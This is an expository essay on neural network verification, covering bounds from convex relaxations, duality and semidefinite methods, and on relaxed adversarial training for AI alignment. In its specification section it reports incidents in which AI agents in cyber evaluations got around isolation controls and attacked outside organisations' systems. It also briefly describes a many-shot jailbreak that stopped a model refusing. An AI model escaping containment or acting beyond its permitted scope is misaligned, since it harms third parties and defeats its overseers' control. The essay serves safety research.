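# Convex relaxations in neural network verification and relaxed adversaries in AI alignment

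## Worst-case claims and two ways of relaxing them

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, where a tiny change to a picture can change the predicted label. Some researchers in AI alignment, which studies whether AI systems do what their developers intend, want similar assurance that a capable model will never do something catastrophic, even in situations that nobody managed to reproduce in training.

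Verification and alignment researchers both want to search for failures, but an exact search is too hard, so they make it easier by searching over more than the real inputs. Verification researchers usually choose a larger set that is convex (a straight line between any two members stays inside it), because bounding a score over such a set is often quick. Alignment researchers have proposed searching over descriptions of situations, or over changes to a model's internal activity. Despite their similarity, the two approaches don't support the same conclusions.

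### Failure as a number

For these purposes, a network is a function. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard description. The input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds fixed constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A classifier's last layer holds one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer.

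To define failure, we need another function b, the failure score, which turns the network's output into a single number. The score b(x) is above zero exactly when the network fails on input x. The specification is the mathematical statement of what counts as failure, and it determines b. For a photograph of a sloth, b could be the network's score for "race car" minus its score for "sloth". We also have to choose the set X of inputs to consider, which here might contain every image that differs only slightly from the photograph. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows an image of a sloth that a classifier labels a race car, with more than 99% confidence, after a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel.

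A worst-case claim is then a claim about one number, M(X), the largest value that b takes anywhere in X. If M(X) is below zero, the network fails on no member of X. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) sets up verification this way, as a search for the largest violation of the specification. The same form covers requirements quite different from the sloth example, such as that an output never fall when an input rises. But someone has to specify b and X, which is far harder for "catastrophe" than for sloths.

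### Why testing falls short

Machine learning systems are ordinarily evaluated on their average performance. A developer draws test cases from the same source as the training data and counts the failures. A long run of clean tests is good evidence that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. Suppose every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, and n independent tests then produce no failures. The chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten million uses is therefore about 91%. This assumes that deployment looks exactly like testing, and the chance could be higher if it doesn't.

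Kohli and colleagues describe agents trained by reinforcement learning to navigate a 3D environment. The agents matched human performance on average but failed to find the goal in some simple mazes. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes. Uesato, Kohli and colleagues (2018) found that random testing can miss an agent's failures entirely, and that even using as much computation for evaluation as for training is sometimes not enough.

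The obvious improvement on random testing is to search for failing inputs deliberately, and this literature calls any procedure that does so an adversary. With a good adversary, Kohli and colleagues could find failures in minutes that random tests would have taken days to find, if they found them at all. The most common adversary against classifiers is the gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that most increases b.

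The adversary, though, returns the score of one particular input, which cannot exceed the maximum over the set, so b(x) ≤ M(X). If b(x) is positive, the network has failed. If it is negative, the network is fine on this input, but a better attack might still have found a worse one. Kohli and colleagues report that many models looked robust against weak attacks but had essentially zero accuracy against stronger ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the general problem in 2018 with a thought experiment in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. Because the world is many times more complex than any training procedure, failures would occur in the world that the training procedure could never reach.

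Dvijotham and colleagues prove that computing M(X) exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method runs in manageable time on every instance as networks grow. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reported that exact methods could take several hours or longer on a single example, for networks with only a few hundred hidden units.

### Bounding the worst case from above

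Testing gives a lower bound on M(X), while a relaxation can give an upper bound by replacing the hard maximisation with an easier one over a larger set.

An input to a network fixes the value of every unit inside it, so each real case corresponds to one complete record of the input, all the intermediate values and the output. Verification enlarges the set of these records rather than X itself. The relaxed set, R, contains all of them plus others that no input could produce. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states the requirement as a containment, meaning that every assignment of values that the exact network allows must also satisfy the relaxed constraints. Since b depends only on the output part of a record, it is also defined for the impossible records.

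A toy network shows how relaxation can introduce false failures. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), and a failure score b = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5. As x rises, h₁ rises by as much as h₂ falls, so their sum is always 1, b is always −0.5, and the network never fails. Suppose the relaxed problem keeps the bounds of 0 and 1 on each unit but drops the requirement that the same x determines both. The relaxed set then includes the record h₁ = h₂ = 1, where b is 0.5. This is a spurious failure, meaning that no real input produces it.

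For any R that contains the real cases, four numbers stand in a fixed order:

b(x) ≤ M(X) ≤ M(R) ≤ U

The leftmost term is the score of any input that someone has tried. M(X) is the true worst case, and M(R) cannot be smaller, because enlarging a set never lowers its maximum. U is the certified bound, which the worst case provably cannot exceed. Verifiers often use a U somewhat above M(R), since even the relaxed maximum can be slow to compute. If U is below zero, so is every term to its left, and the network is safe on every input in X, tried or not. If U is above zero, the result is "unknown". In the toy network, the true worst case is −0.5 but U is 0.5, a gap of 1, so the network is safe but goes uncertified.

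Raghunathan and colleagues write out such a chain for networks with one hidden layer. It goes from an arbitrary attack to the best possible attack, and then to the value of a convex problem that a computer can solve. How tight the bound is depends on the relaxation, and common relaxations, such as interval and triangle bounds, differ a good deal.

A method is sound if its "safe" verdict is always true. A sound method can still return "unknown" any number of times, which is why Dvijotham and colleagues call their method sound but incomplete. A complete method, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. Complete methods usually use branch and bound. When the relaxed problem gives no verdict, they split it into smaller problems and try again.

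Zhang and colleagues work through an example with a small network that has two inputs. (Their signs are reversed here to match b, so a positive value means possible failure.) The verifier first returned a value of 2.1 with a spurious counterexample. Branch and bound then split the problem on whether the input to one ReLU was positive or negative. Both halves raised false alarms, so it split each of them again. Of the four resulting pieces, two were safe at −0.4 and one raised a false alarm at 0.3. The last, at 1.4, contained a genuine failing input, so the network did violate its specification, though the first false alarm was not evidence of this. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that splitting helps because fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes the ReLU linear, which removes its share of the relaxation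 error. However, the number of pieces can become very large.

The term "complete" is used in two senses. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier complete if it answers "safe" whenever the network is safe. An attack that answers "safe" whenever it finds no failing input meets this definition, because a safe network has no failing inputs to find. It is still unsound, because it can miss failing inputs that do exist. Worst-case claims depend on the stronger sense, in which a complete verifier ends with either a proof or a real counterexample.

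Szász and colleagues show that a proof that is sound for exact real numbers can fail for the deployed network. The deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, in which the order of operations matters. In one standard format and rounding mode, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The researchers built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed behaviour correctly. A claim that a network is "provably safe" therefore depends on an assumption about the machine's arithmetic. Because the test networks were deliberately malicious, the result does not show that ordinary networks routinely violate their certificates.

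### Searching a larger set without bounding it

Now suppose someone runs a gradient attack over a larger set R instead of computing an upper bound. By the same reasoning as before, the value g that the attack returns is at most M(R), but it may be higher or lower than M(X).

A relaxed attack on the toy network can overestimate or underestimate the true worst case of −0.5. It returns 0.5 if it reaches h₁ = h₂ = 1, and −0.7 if it runs out of steps at h₁ = h₂ = 0.4. So a relaxed attack may raise a false alarm or miss a real failure.

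In the toy network, R contains every real case by construction. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while a gradient attack perturbs its internal activations. There, R typically consists of internal states close to those that training examples produce, and some dangerous input might produce a state far from all of them. Without a proof that this cannot happen, the step M(X) ≤ M(R) is also unjustified, and even a perfect search of R would not bound the real worst case.

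The two approaches therefore differ in whether R provably contains the real cases and whether they bound the maximum over R or only search for it. A method can have one of these guarantees without the other. Running an attack over a sound relaxation proves nothing about safety, but it can show that the relaxation is too loose to certify anything. Computing a rigorous bound over a small ball of internal states proves a theorem about the ball, but the theorem covers only those real inputs whose internal states fall inside it.

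Relaxed search may still be useful, because training a model against failures that could never occur may well remove some that could. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. By contrast, a certified bound below zero proves, without experiments, that the model does not fail on any case in X.

### The adversary and the certificate

The idea that verification and adversarial search are two approaches to the same problem, and that alignment might borrow from both, dates to Christiano's 2018 discussion of worst-case guarantees. He distinguished malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, from benign ones, in which it performs poorly. He cared mostly about malign failures and thought this narrower target made success more likely, though he granted that the distinction is not always clear. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a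 later essay that builds on his proposal, adopts the corresponding standard that a model must always behave acceptably but only has to perform well on average.

Christiano connects the two sides using duality from optimisation theory. A maximisation problem (the primal) is paired with another problem (the dual), whose solutions are proofs that the maximum cannot exceed some value. In adversarial training, the primal is the adversary's task of finding an input on which the system behaves badly. The dual is a list of all the inputs, with a check that each one is fine. That list is exponentially long and, relatedly, the adversary's task is exponentially hard.

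He describes verification as making the adversary's job easier by expanding the set of allowed attacks. The aim is to show that no attack exists, and if an adversary with extra freedom cannot succeed, a real one cannot either. A careful choice of freedoms can also make the proof much shorter than a list of every possible attack.

The toy network has a short proof of this kind. Let the adversary choose x, h₁ and h₂ independently between 0 and 1, so that it may break the network's wiring, but charge it a price for doing so. Over this range the wiring amounts to h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x, and the adversary now maximises

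h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 + p(x − h₁) + q(1 − x − h₂)

where p and q are the prices. A real input keeps to the wiring, so both penalty terms vanish and its score is unchanged. Whatever the prices, then, the adversary's best result is at least the true worst case, and so it is a valid certified bound. With both prices at 0 the bound is 0.5, as before. At 0.5 each it falls to 0. At 1 each, everything the adversary controls cancels out and the bound is −0.5, which is exactly right. Two numbers have done the work of checking every x between 0 and 1. Optimisation textbooks call this property weak duality, and Dvijotham and colleagues apply it to whole networks, with prices on the wiring of every layer. Because any prices give a valid bound, they can stop the computation whenever they like and still have a proof of something.

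Other styles of proof give the adversary different freedoms. Christiano observed that if the proofs are in first-order logic, the adversary may offer any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack. For sum-of-squares proofs, it may offer a "pseudodistribution" over attacks, which is roughly a table of averages that passes a limited set of the consistency checks a real probability distribution would pass, but may not correspond to any real distribution.

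Christiano then suggested that it might be possible to do without a formal specification, a step that verification researchers had not needed. One could start from a catastrophe-checker, a person, program or model that judges whether a given behaviour is catastrophic, and extend it to judge the adversary's relaxed attacks too. An adversary could then search against that checker, proposing, for example, pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions that each stand for many possible inputs. Christiano acknowledged that the dual would no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense and would instead have what he called a subtle statistical interpretation. With a checker in place of a formula, the inequality M(X) ≤ M(R) holds only if the checker judges every description that covers a catastrophic input to be catastrophic, and U has no obvious counterpart. The Alignment Research Center's later *Estimating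 Tail Risk in Neural Networks* pursues a related goal, estimating the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one.

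## Stating what counts as a failure and which cases are covered

Someone has to choose the failure score b and the set of cases X before computing a bound or starting a search. A proof holds only for those two choices, so a poor choice can make a correct proof useless. Both choices are fairly routine for image classifiers, but not for an AI agent that can reach other people's computers.

### Linear specifications and richer ones

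Most verification work uses a failure score that is a linear function of the network's outputs. If y₁ to yₘ are the output scores, then

b = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₘyₘ + c₀

where the c's are fixed numbers. The standard case is the margin between two class scores. In the sloth example, the coefficient is 1 for "race car", −1 for "sloth" and 0 for everything else. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such checks, one for each wrong label. The constant c₀ can express a limit, such as a steering angle that must stay below 30 degrees.

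Linear scores are convenient because once a verifier has enclosed the outputs in a convex set, finding the largest score over that set is a standard convex problem.

A margin treats every wrong label alike. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) points out that a self-driving car's vision system may safely mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. The paper extends verification to scores that capture such differences.

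One specification uses distances between labels, small for "truck" and "ship" and large for "truck" and "bird". It requires the expected distance between the classifier's answer and the true label to be at most a threshold ε. The softmax turns the classifier's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the true label is "truck", "ship" is at distance 0.1, "bird" is at distance 1 and ε is 0.23. A classifier that gives truck 60%, ship 30% and bird 10% has an expected distance of 0.13 and passes. If it instead gives ship 10% and bird 30%, the expected distance rises to 0.31 and it fails, even though "truck" is still the top label and it would pass a margin check.

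Multiplying through by the softmax's total leaves the failure score

b = Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)(dⱼ − ε)

where dⱼ is the distance from label j to the true label. Only the exponential is nonlinear. Given a lower and an upper bound on yⱼ, a verifier can enclose the exponential between its own curve and the straight line that joins the curve's two ends. Between 0 and 1, for instance, the curve is at about 1.65 at the midpoint and the line at about 1.86. The relaxed problem may use any value in between. Qin and colleagues call a specification convex-relaxable if some efficient procedure can enclose all the combinations of input, output and failure score in a convex set like this.

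They also checked a network that predicts the next state of a pendulum with friction. Such a pendulum loses energy, so the predicted energy must never exceed the present energy. The energy is mgh + ½ml²ω², for mass m, gravitational acceleration g, height h, length l and angular velocity ω, and the squared term makes the specification quadratic. The remaining specification required a system that reads and adds handwritten digits to keep the expected error in the sum below a limit.

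To see how tight their bounds were, Qin and colleagues compared the share of test examples they could certify with the share on which a gradient attack found no violation. The true share of safe examples lies between the two. For label distances on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the shares differed by less than 0.9 percentage points for pixel changes of up to 6/255 of the brightness range. For sums of two digits, they differed by under 1.5 points at 2/255 but by about 13 points at 6/255. They suspect that multiplying the digits' probabilities loosened the relaxation. The pendulum has only three state variables, so they could check it by brute force on a grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, 73.98% of test states passed the grid check, while the relaxation certified 70.00% and ran about ten times faster.

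The specifications also exposed faults that accuracy tests missed. Two pendulum models predicted about equally well on held-out data, but the verifier certified the first on 64% of test states and the second on 35%. Across 200 predicted steps, the first model settled at rest, as a real pendulum does, while the second kept swinging. This is less surprising because the researchers had trained the first model with a penalty for breaking the energy rule.

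In all of these examples, a person could write down the score, using physics for the energy formula and WordNet, a database of word meanings, for the label distances. But nobody can write a formula over pixels for "there is a stop sign in this picture". Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore train a second network to detect stop signs. They then verify the rule "if the detector reports a stop sign, the driving network decelerates". In terms of b, the failure score is the smaller of two margins: the detector's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and the highest score for any other driving command minus the score for "decelerate". It is positive only when the detector reports a stop sign and the driving network does not decelerate.

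Their experiments used a simpler rule, that a classifier must agree with a detector for one class of image. The networks were tiny. For road signs, the images were 16 by 16 pixels, and the classifier had 36 hidden units and the detector 15. The verifier proved the rule for all ten types of road sign they tried. For handwritten digits, every check that finished found a counterexample, though the researchers had not trained the networks to follow the rule. Such a proof depends on the detector, because if the detector misses a stop sign, the rule places no constraint on the driving network. If the detector never answered "yes", the rule would be true of any driving network. Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data from the network under test, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things.

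### What each method needs from a specification

A bound method has to enclose every nonlinear step between the input and the failure score, so it needs a formula for each one. The score can come from a detector network, whose weights are available, but not from a panel of human judges, whose judgments have no known formula.

A gradient attack needs only the derivative of b, which shows how each small change to the input affects the score. Whenever a step takes x outside the set X, Qin and colleagues move it back to the nearest point inside. The attack doesn't require an enclosure, so b can be a very large network. But b has to change gradually, because a score of 1 for failure and 0 for success is flat almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to move in.

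A sampler runs the system repeatedly and counts the failures, so it needs only a yes-or-no judgment on each run. A word filter, a trained classifier or a person can make that judgment.

These differences matter when the failure is one that people worry about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident from July 2026. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This failure is easy to describe in words as an agent acting on computers outside its permitted scope.

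A sampler can use that sentence almost unchanged. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to apply a similar one that same month, after agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff combined automated scanning of transcripts with expert reading and concluded that agents had gone beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. This still took judgement because part of the scope was unwritten. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to avoid social engineering.

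A gradient attack can't use the sentence, because the verdict depends on whose computer received a command and what happened there. Getting from the prompt to the verdict involves drawing words at random and running commands on someone else's server, and neither step has a usable derivative. An attacker has to substitute a score that has one, such as the probability that the model writes one particular command for logging in to a forbidden machine. The attack may then find prompts that produce this command, but the agent could have broken in in many other ways that the score doesn't measure.

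A bound method would need formulas for the model, the random draws, the servers and the judge. A network trained on labelled transcripts might replace the judge, but any proof would then be about that network's verdicts. The servers have no obvious replacement. A more realistic claim for a verifier covers a single step and again uses the linear margin: given this text, the score of a forbidden next word stays below the score of the best permitted one.

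### What a score on the next token leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

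On this account, failure is defined as a set of whole responses. Nazeri and colleagues require that once a response is harmful, it stays harmful whatever text follows. This suits the agent example, since nothing the agent writes later can undo a break-in. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token responses to consider.

The random draws also change what "never" can mean. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling every harmful response has some chance of appearing. The claim that the model never produces one is then false before anyone has tested anything. A more useful failure score is

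b(x) = p(x) − τ

where p(x) is the probability that the response to prompt x is harmful and τ is the largest probability that anyone is willing to accept. The worst case is now the worst prompt, with the luck of the draw already averaged into p(x).

A margin on the next token is a poor substitute for p(x). Suppose a forbidden token always scores 7 below the top token. This passes a margin check easily, but the token may still have a probability of about 0.0009 at each step, and the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 steps can reach about 60%. Keeping that chance below one in a thousand requires a probability of about one in a million or less at each step, which means a margin of about 14. The margin also has to hold after every text the model might have written so far, not just after the original prompt.

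With a large enough margin, the token score would work if failure meant using a banned token, but for the out-of-scope agent hardly any token is bad in itself. The same command to copy a file is legitimate on the test machine and a break-in on somebody else's, and which machine it targets may depend on an address that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. The harm can also be spread over many commands that each look ordinary. The token score can also count harmless output as a failure, as when a model types out an attack command while explaining why it refuses to run it, without affecting any computer.

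After each command, the computer sends back a reply, and the model continues from there. A claim about the agent therefore has to cover what other computers might send it as well as what its user might ask.

### Which cases the set contains

A claim over a set X rules out every failure that might really occur only if all those failures lie in X. This is the coverage condition. When X is a set of internal states, it must contain the states that those failures produce.

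Making X larger can meet the condition, but a large enough set contains failures for any model, however well behaved. In 2018, Christiano argued that an adversary controlling part of a model's internal computation should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but that an adversary with too much power could trivially cause a catastrophic failure. The same two tests are useful for the other kinds of perturbation set.

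A norm ball contains everything within a fixed distance of one input. For images, it usually contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than δ. Qin and colleagues would ideally have verified all "reasonable" inputs, but that set is hard to define, so they settled for balls around test images. A ball contains every failure that slight noise or tampering can cause in that one picture. With δ at 6/255, a small CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck has up to about 10³⁴²² variants, far more than anyone could test, but they all look like the same photograph. A picture of the same truck from another angle is outside the ball, and the next picture the camera takes almost certainly is too.

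As the ball grows, the claim soon becomes impossible to satisfy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every image. At δ = 0.5, it is therefore in the balls around both a truck image and a bird image, and no classifier can give it both labels.

Xie and colleagues start from all possible inputs, rather than those near known images, and remove the implausible ones. They observe that a search over all inputs often finds counterexamples unlike anything the network is meant to handle. Their filter is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, which tends to do badly on unfamiliar material. The claim covers only inputs that the autoencoder reproduces to within a chosen error. These can include new photographs but not strange inputs, and some rare failures may well involve strange inputs.

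Text has no obvious equivalent of a slight change in brightness, so researchers often list permitted edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym or deleting a letter. A person could type any text in the resulting set, so any failure in it is real in that sense. Five choices for each of 20 words give about 95 trillion sentences, but the set covers only the edits that someone thought to permit. It omits the same request in a different order, in another language or at the end of a long conversation. A list that permits too many edits includes some that change the meaning and therefore the right answer.

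Many language systems first convert a sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a verifier can work with a box around embeddings instead of a list of sentences. *NLP Verification* (2024) distinguishes geometric subspaces, which are built without using what sentences mean, from semantic subspaces, which are built from a sentence and edited versions of it. In one example, the box encloses the embeddings of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six variants with changed words.

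A proof over the box covers those seven sentences and, unlike a list, any other sentence whose embedding falls inside, including ones nobody thought of. But much of the box may correspond to no sentence. If the embedding has 30 numbers, the box has over a billion corners, and only seven sentences determine their positions. The box may also contain sentences that mean something else and deserve a different answer. A paraphrase whose embedding falls outside the box is not covered, however close it is in meaning.

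**Regions of internal activations.** The set of covered cases can also consist of a model's internal activations, as in latent adversarial training. Such a region covers any prompt, known or unfamiliar, whose activations fall inside it, but its size doesn't show how many dangerous prompts produce activations outside it.

Some states in such a region may correspond to no prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations. It proves that, under its assumptions, there is zero probability that any prompt produces exactly the same state as steering. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous space.

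The proof treats the squared distance between a steered state and a prompt's state as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. The set of zeros of such a function has zero volume unless the function is zero everywhere, so a model with randomly initialised weights almost surely has no exact match. The result covers random steering vectors as well as the usual kind, which researchers compute by subtracting the average activations on one group of prompts from those on another. Even if someone builds a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next.

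Mishra and colleagues conclude that a failure under steering is not, by itself, evidence that a prompt could cause the same failure. That seems right, but activation regions can still be useful. Verifiers routinely use norm balls, even though digital images are finite in number and a random point in a norm ball almost surely matches no image file. For predicting failures, it matters more whether some prompt produces a state close enough to the steered one to make the model behave in the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their theorem also does not cover models that store numbers at reduced precision.

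In one of their experiments, they filled prompts with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 to 64 examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered states than they were without the examples. So a region around steered states can miss prompts that produce much the same behaviour through a different internal process.

Activation regions can also be too large, which happens easily near the end of the network. At the last layer, the token scores are linear in the activations. Suppose a forbidden token's score is 6 below the top token's, and the weight vectors of the two tokens differ by a vector of length 2. Moving the activations by just over 3 in the direction of that difference puts the forbidden token ahead. This is true of any model with those numbers, so the attack's success is almost no evidence of whether a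 prompt could put the forbidden token ahead.

The set of covered cases can also be defined by a description in words, as with Christiano's pseudo-inputs. "The agent finds a working password for a machine outside the test" covers every history that fits, whatever the password looks like and however the agent found it. This approach misses situations that nobody thinks to describe, and it can be unclear whether a particular case fits a description. A description can also include the failure itself. "The agent is in a situation where it attacks a stranger's computer" guarantees a failure by definition, even if no such situation can arise.

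For the out-of-scope agent, a single case is a whole history of instructions, commands and replies. Neither a norm ball around the opening prompt nor a list of reworded prompts specifies what other computers will send back later. A region of activations might contain the states that those replies produce, but confirming this would require bounding the effect of replies that nobody has seen. The description of the stray password covers such histories directly. Most of them may be harmless, so someone or something then has to judge whether the model would use the password in any of them.

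## Computing an upper bound with a convex relaxation

Given b and X, a verifier has to compute U, a certified upper bound on b over X. The usual relaxations differ in how closely they approximate the network's behaviour and how long the bound takes to compute. Most of these differences appear in a network small enough to work through by hand.

This one has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

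z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

The output is f = h₁ + h₂. The specification is that f stays below 2.5, so b = f − 2.5.

The specification holds. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, f is 2x₁. If only one is positive, f equals that one, and if neither is, f is 0. None of these can exceed 2, so the true maximum of f is 2. We found this by checking every combination of signs. There are four combinations for two ReLUs but about 10⁹⁰ for 300, so a practical method has to avoid listing them.

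### Intervals

Interval bound propagation is the cheapest method. It carries a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every unit, layer by layer from the input. A unit z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound, so

u(z) = Σ max(wⱼ, 0)·uⱼ + Σ min(wⱼ, 0)·lⱼ + c

Swapping uⱼ and lⱼ gives l(z). A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so h lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

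In the example, z₁ and z₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and f is at most 4. This bound is above 2.5, so the verdict is "unknown". For f to reach 4, z₁ and z₂ would both have to be 2, but z₁ is 2 only when x₂ = 1, and z₂ is 2 only when x₂ = −1. Separate intervals for z₁ and z₂ don't capture that both depend on the same x₂.

### A triangle around each ReLU

A tighter method keeps the relation between each ReLU's input and its output. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. In either case the ReLU is stable, and no relaxation is necessary. An unstable ReLU, with l below 0 and u above it, has a bend in its graph, and three inequalities enclose the graph in a triangle:

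h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The top edge is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. The line is furthest above the true value at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). Looser bounds on z therefore make the triangle taller, and the error carries into later layers.

Both ReLUs in the example have l = −2 and u = 2, so h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two top edges gives

f ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

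The bound of 3 improves on 4 because x₂ cancels, but it is still above 2.5. The spurious failure is now a record such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, although the real hidden values for those inputs are both 1.

### Linear bound propagation

CROWN and related methods apply this idea to deep networks by working backwards from the output. They start with the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values and replace each h with a straight line in z. Since z is itself a weighted sum of the values one layer earlier, substituting it in gives a new weighted sum, and the procedure repeats until only the inputs are left. The result has the form

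f ≤ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + a₀

If each input lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most |a₁| + … + |aₙ| + a₀. In the example above, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and a₀ = 2, so the bound is 3.

Where h has a positive weight, the line has to lie above the ReLU, so the top edge of the triangle serves. Where the weight is negative, the line has to lie below. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 qualifies, and the choice can matter a good deal. Suppose the output were h₁ − h₂, whose true maximum is also 2. Then

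h₁ − h₂ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 − αz₂

With α = 1 the bound is 3, while with α = 0 it is exactly 2.

CROWN sets each neuron's α by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, searches for the values that give the tightest bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method step by step. The search can use gradients, as an attack does, but here even a poor search gives a true bound, because every α between 0 and 1 does. Stopping early only leaves the bound looser than it could have been.

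The method also needs l and u for every hidden unit, which it computes by treating each unit in turn as if it were the output. These computations run well in parallel on graphics processors. Chiu and colleagues report that bound propagation works on networks with millions of neurons.

### The linear program and its dual

Bound propagation uses one line for each side of each ReLU. A linear program, which maximises a linear score subject to linear constraints, can use all three sides of every triangle at once:

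maximise h₁ + h₂

subject to h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2, and the same for h₂

with z₁, z₂ and the input ranges as before. A standard solver finds the exact maximum, which in this case is again 3, because only the top edges limit the score. In deeper networks the linear program can give a lower value than bound propagation.

The dual of this program uses prices, as the earlier toy network did. Drop the two top-edge constraints and put prices λ₁ and λ₂, neither of them negative, on breaking them:

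h₁ + h₂ + λ₁((z₁ + 2)/2 − h₁) + λ₂((z₂ + 2)/2 − h₂)

Let g(λ₁, λ₂) be the largest value of this expression when x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1 and h₁ and h₂ range from 0 to 2. In a record that satisfies the top-edge constraints, both brackets are zero or positive, so the added terms cannot lower its score. Since g is the maximum over a set that includes all these records, it is at least as large as the linear program's answer, which is at least as large as the true maximum. This holds for any non-negative λ₁ and λ₂, so any feasible point of the dual gives a certified upper bound.

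Setting both Lagrange multipliers to 0 gives an upper bound of 4, the same as the interval bound. Setting them to ½ each gives 3.5, and setting them to 1 each gives 3. Setting them to 2 each gives 6, which is still a valid bound but is looser than the interval bound. No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 3. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) proves that the best dual bound equals the relaxed maximum under mild conditions. It also shows that CROWN amounts to a quick way of setting the multipliers in one backward pass. In the example, that pass sets them to the coefficients of h₁ and h₂ in f, which are both 1.

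### Semidefinite relaxation

Quadratic constraints can describe a ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The last of these forces h to be either 0 or z, but it contains products of unknowns, which a linear program cannot handle. A semidefinite relaxation puts all the products in a table. For the example, the table has a row and a column for each of 1, x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂, and the entry for x₁ and h₂ stands for x₁h₂. The relaxation then lets the entries vary as separate numbers, subject to the constraints above and the requirement that the table be positive semidefinite. This means the square of any weighted sum of the five quantities, computed from the table's entries, is never negative.

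This is enough to prove the specification. The constraints give h₁² = h₁z₁ and h₂² = h₂z₂. Writing d for h₁ − h₂, adding the two equations and rearranging gives

(f − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2

The second square is not negative, so f − x₁ is at most √2, and f is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.414. This is exactly the semidefinite bound for the example. It is below 2.5, so the property holds, and we can prove this without considering the signs of z₁ and z₂. The products in the table relate the two units to each other, which the separate triangles do not.

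The table's size grows with the square of the number of units, so 10,000 units need 100 million entries. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with recent solvers and hardware.

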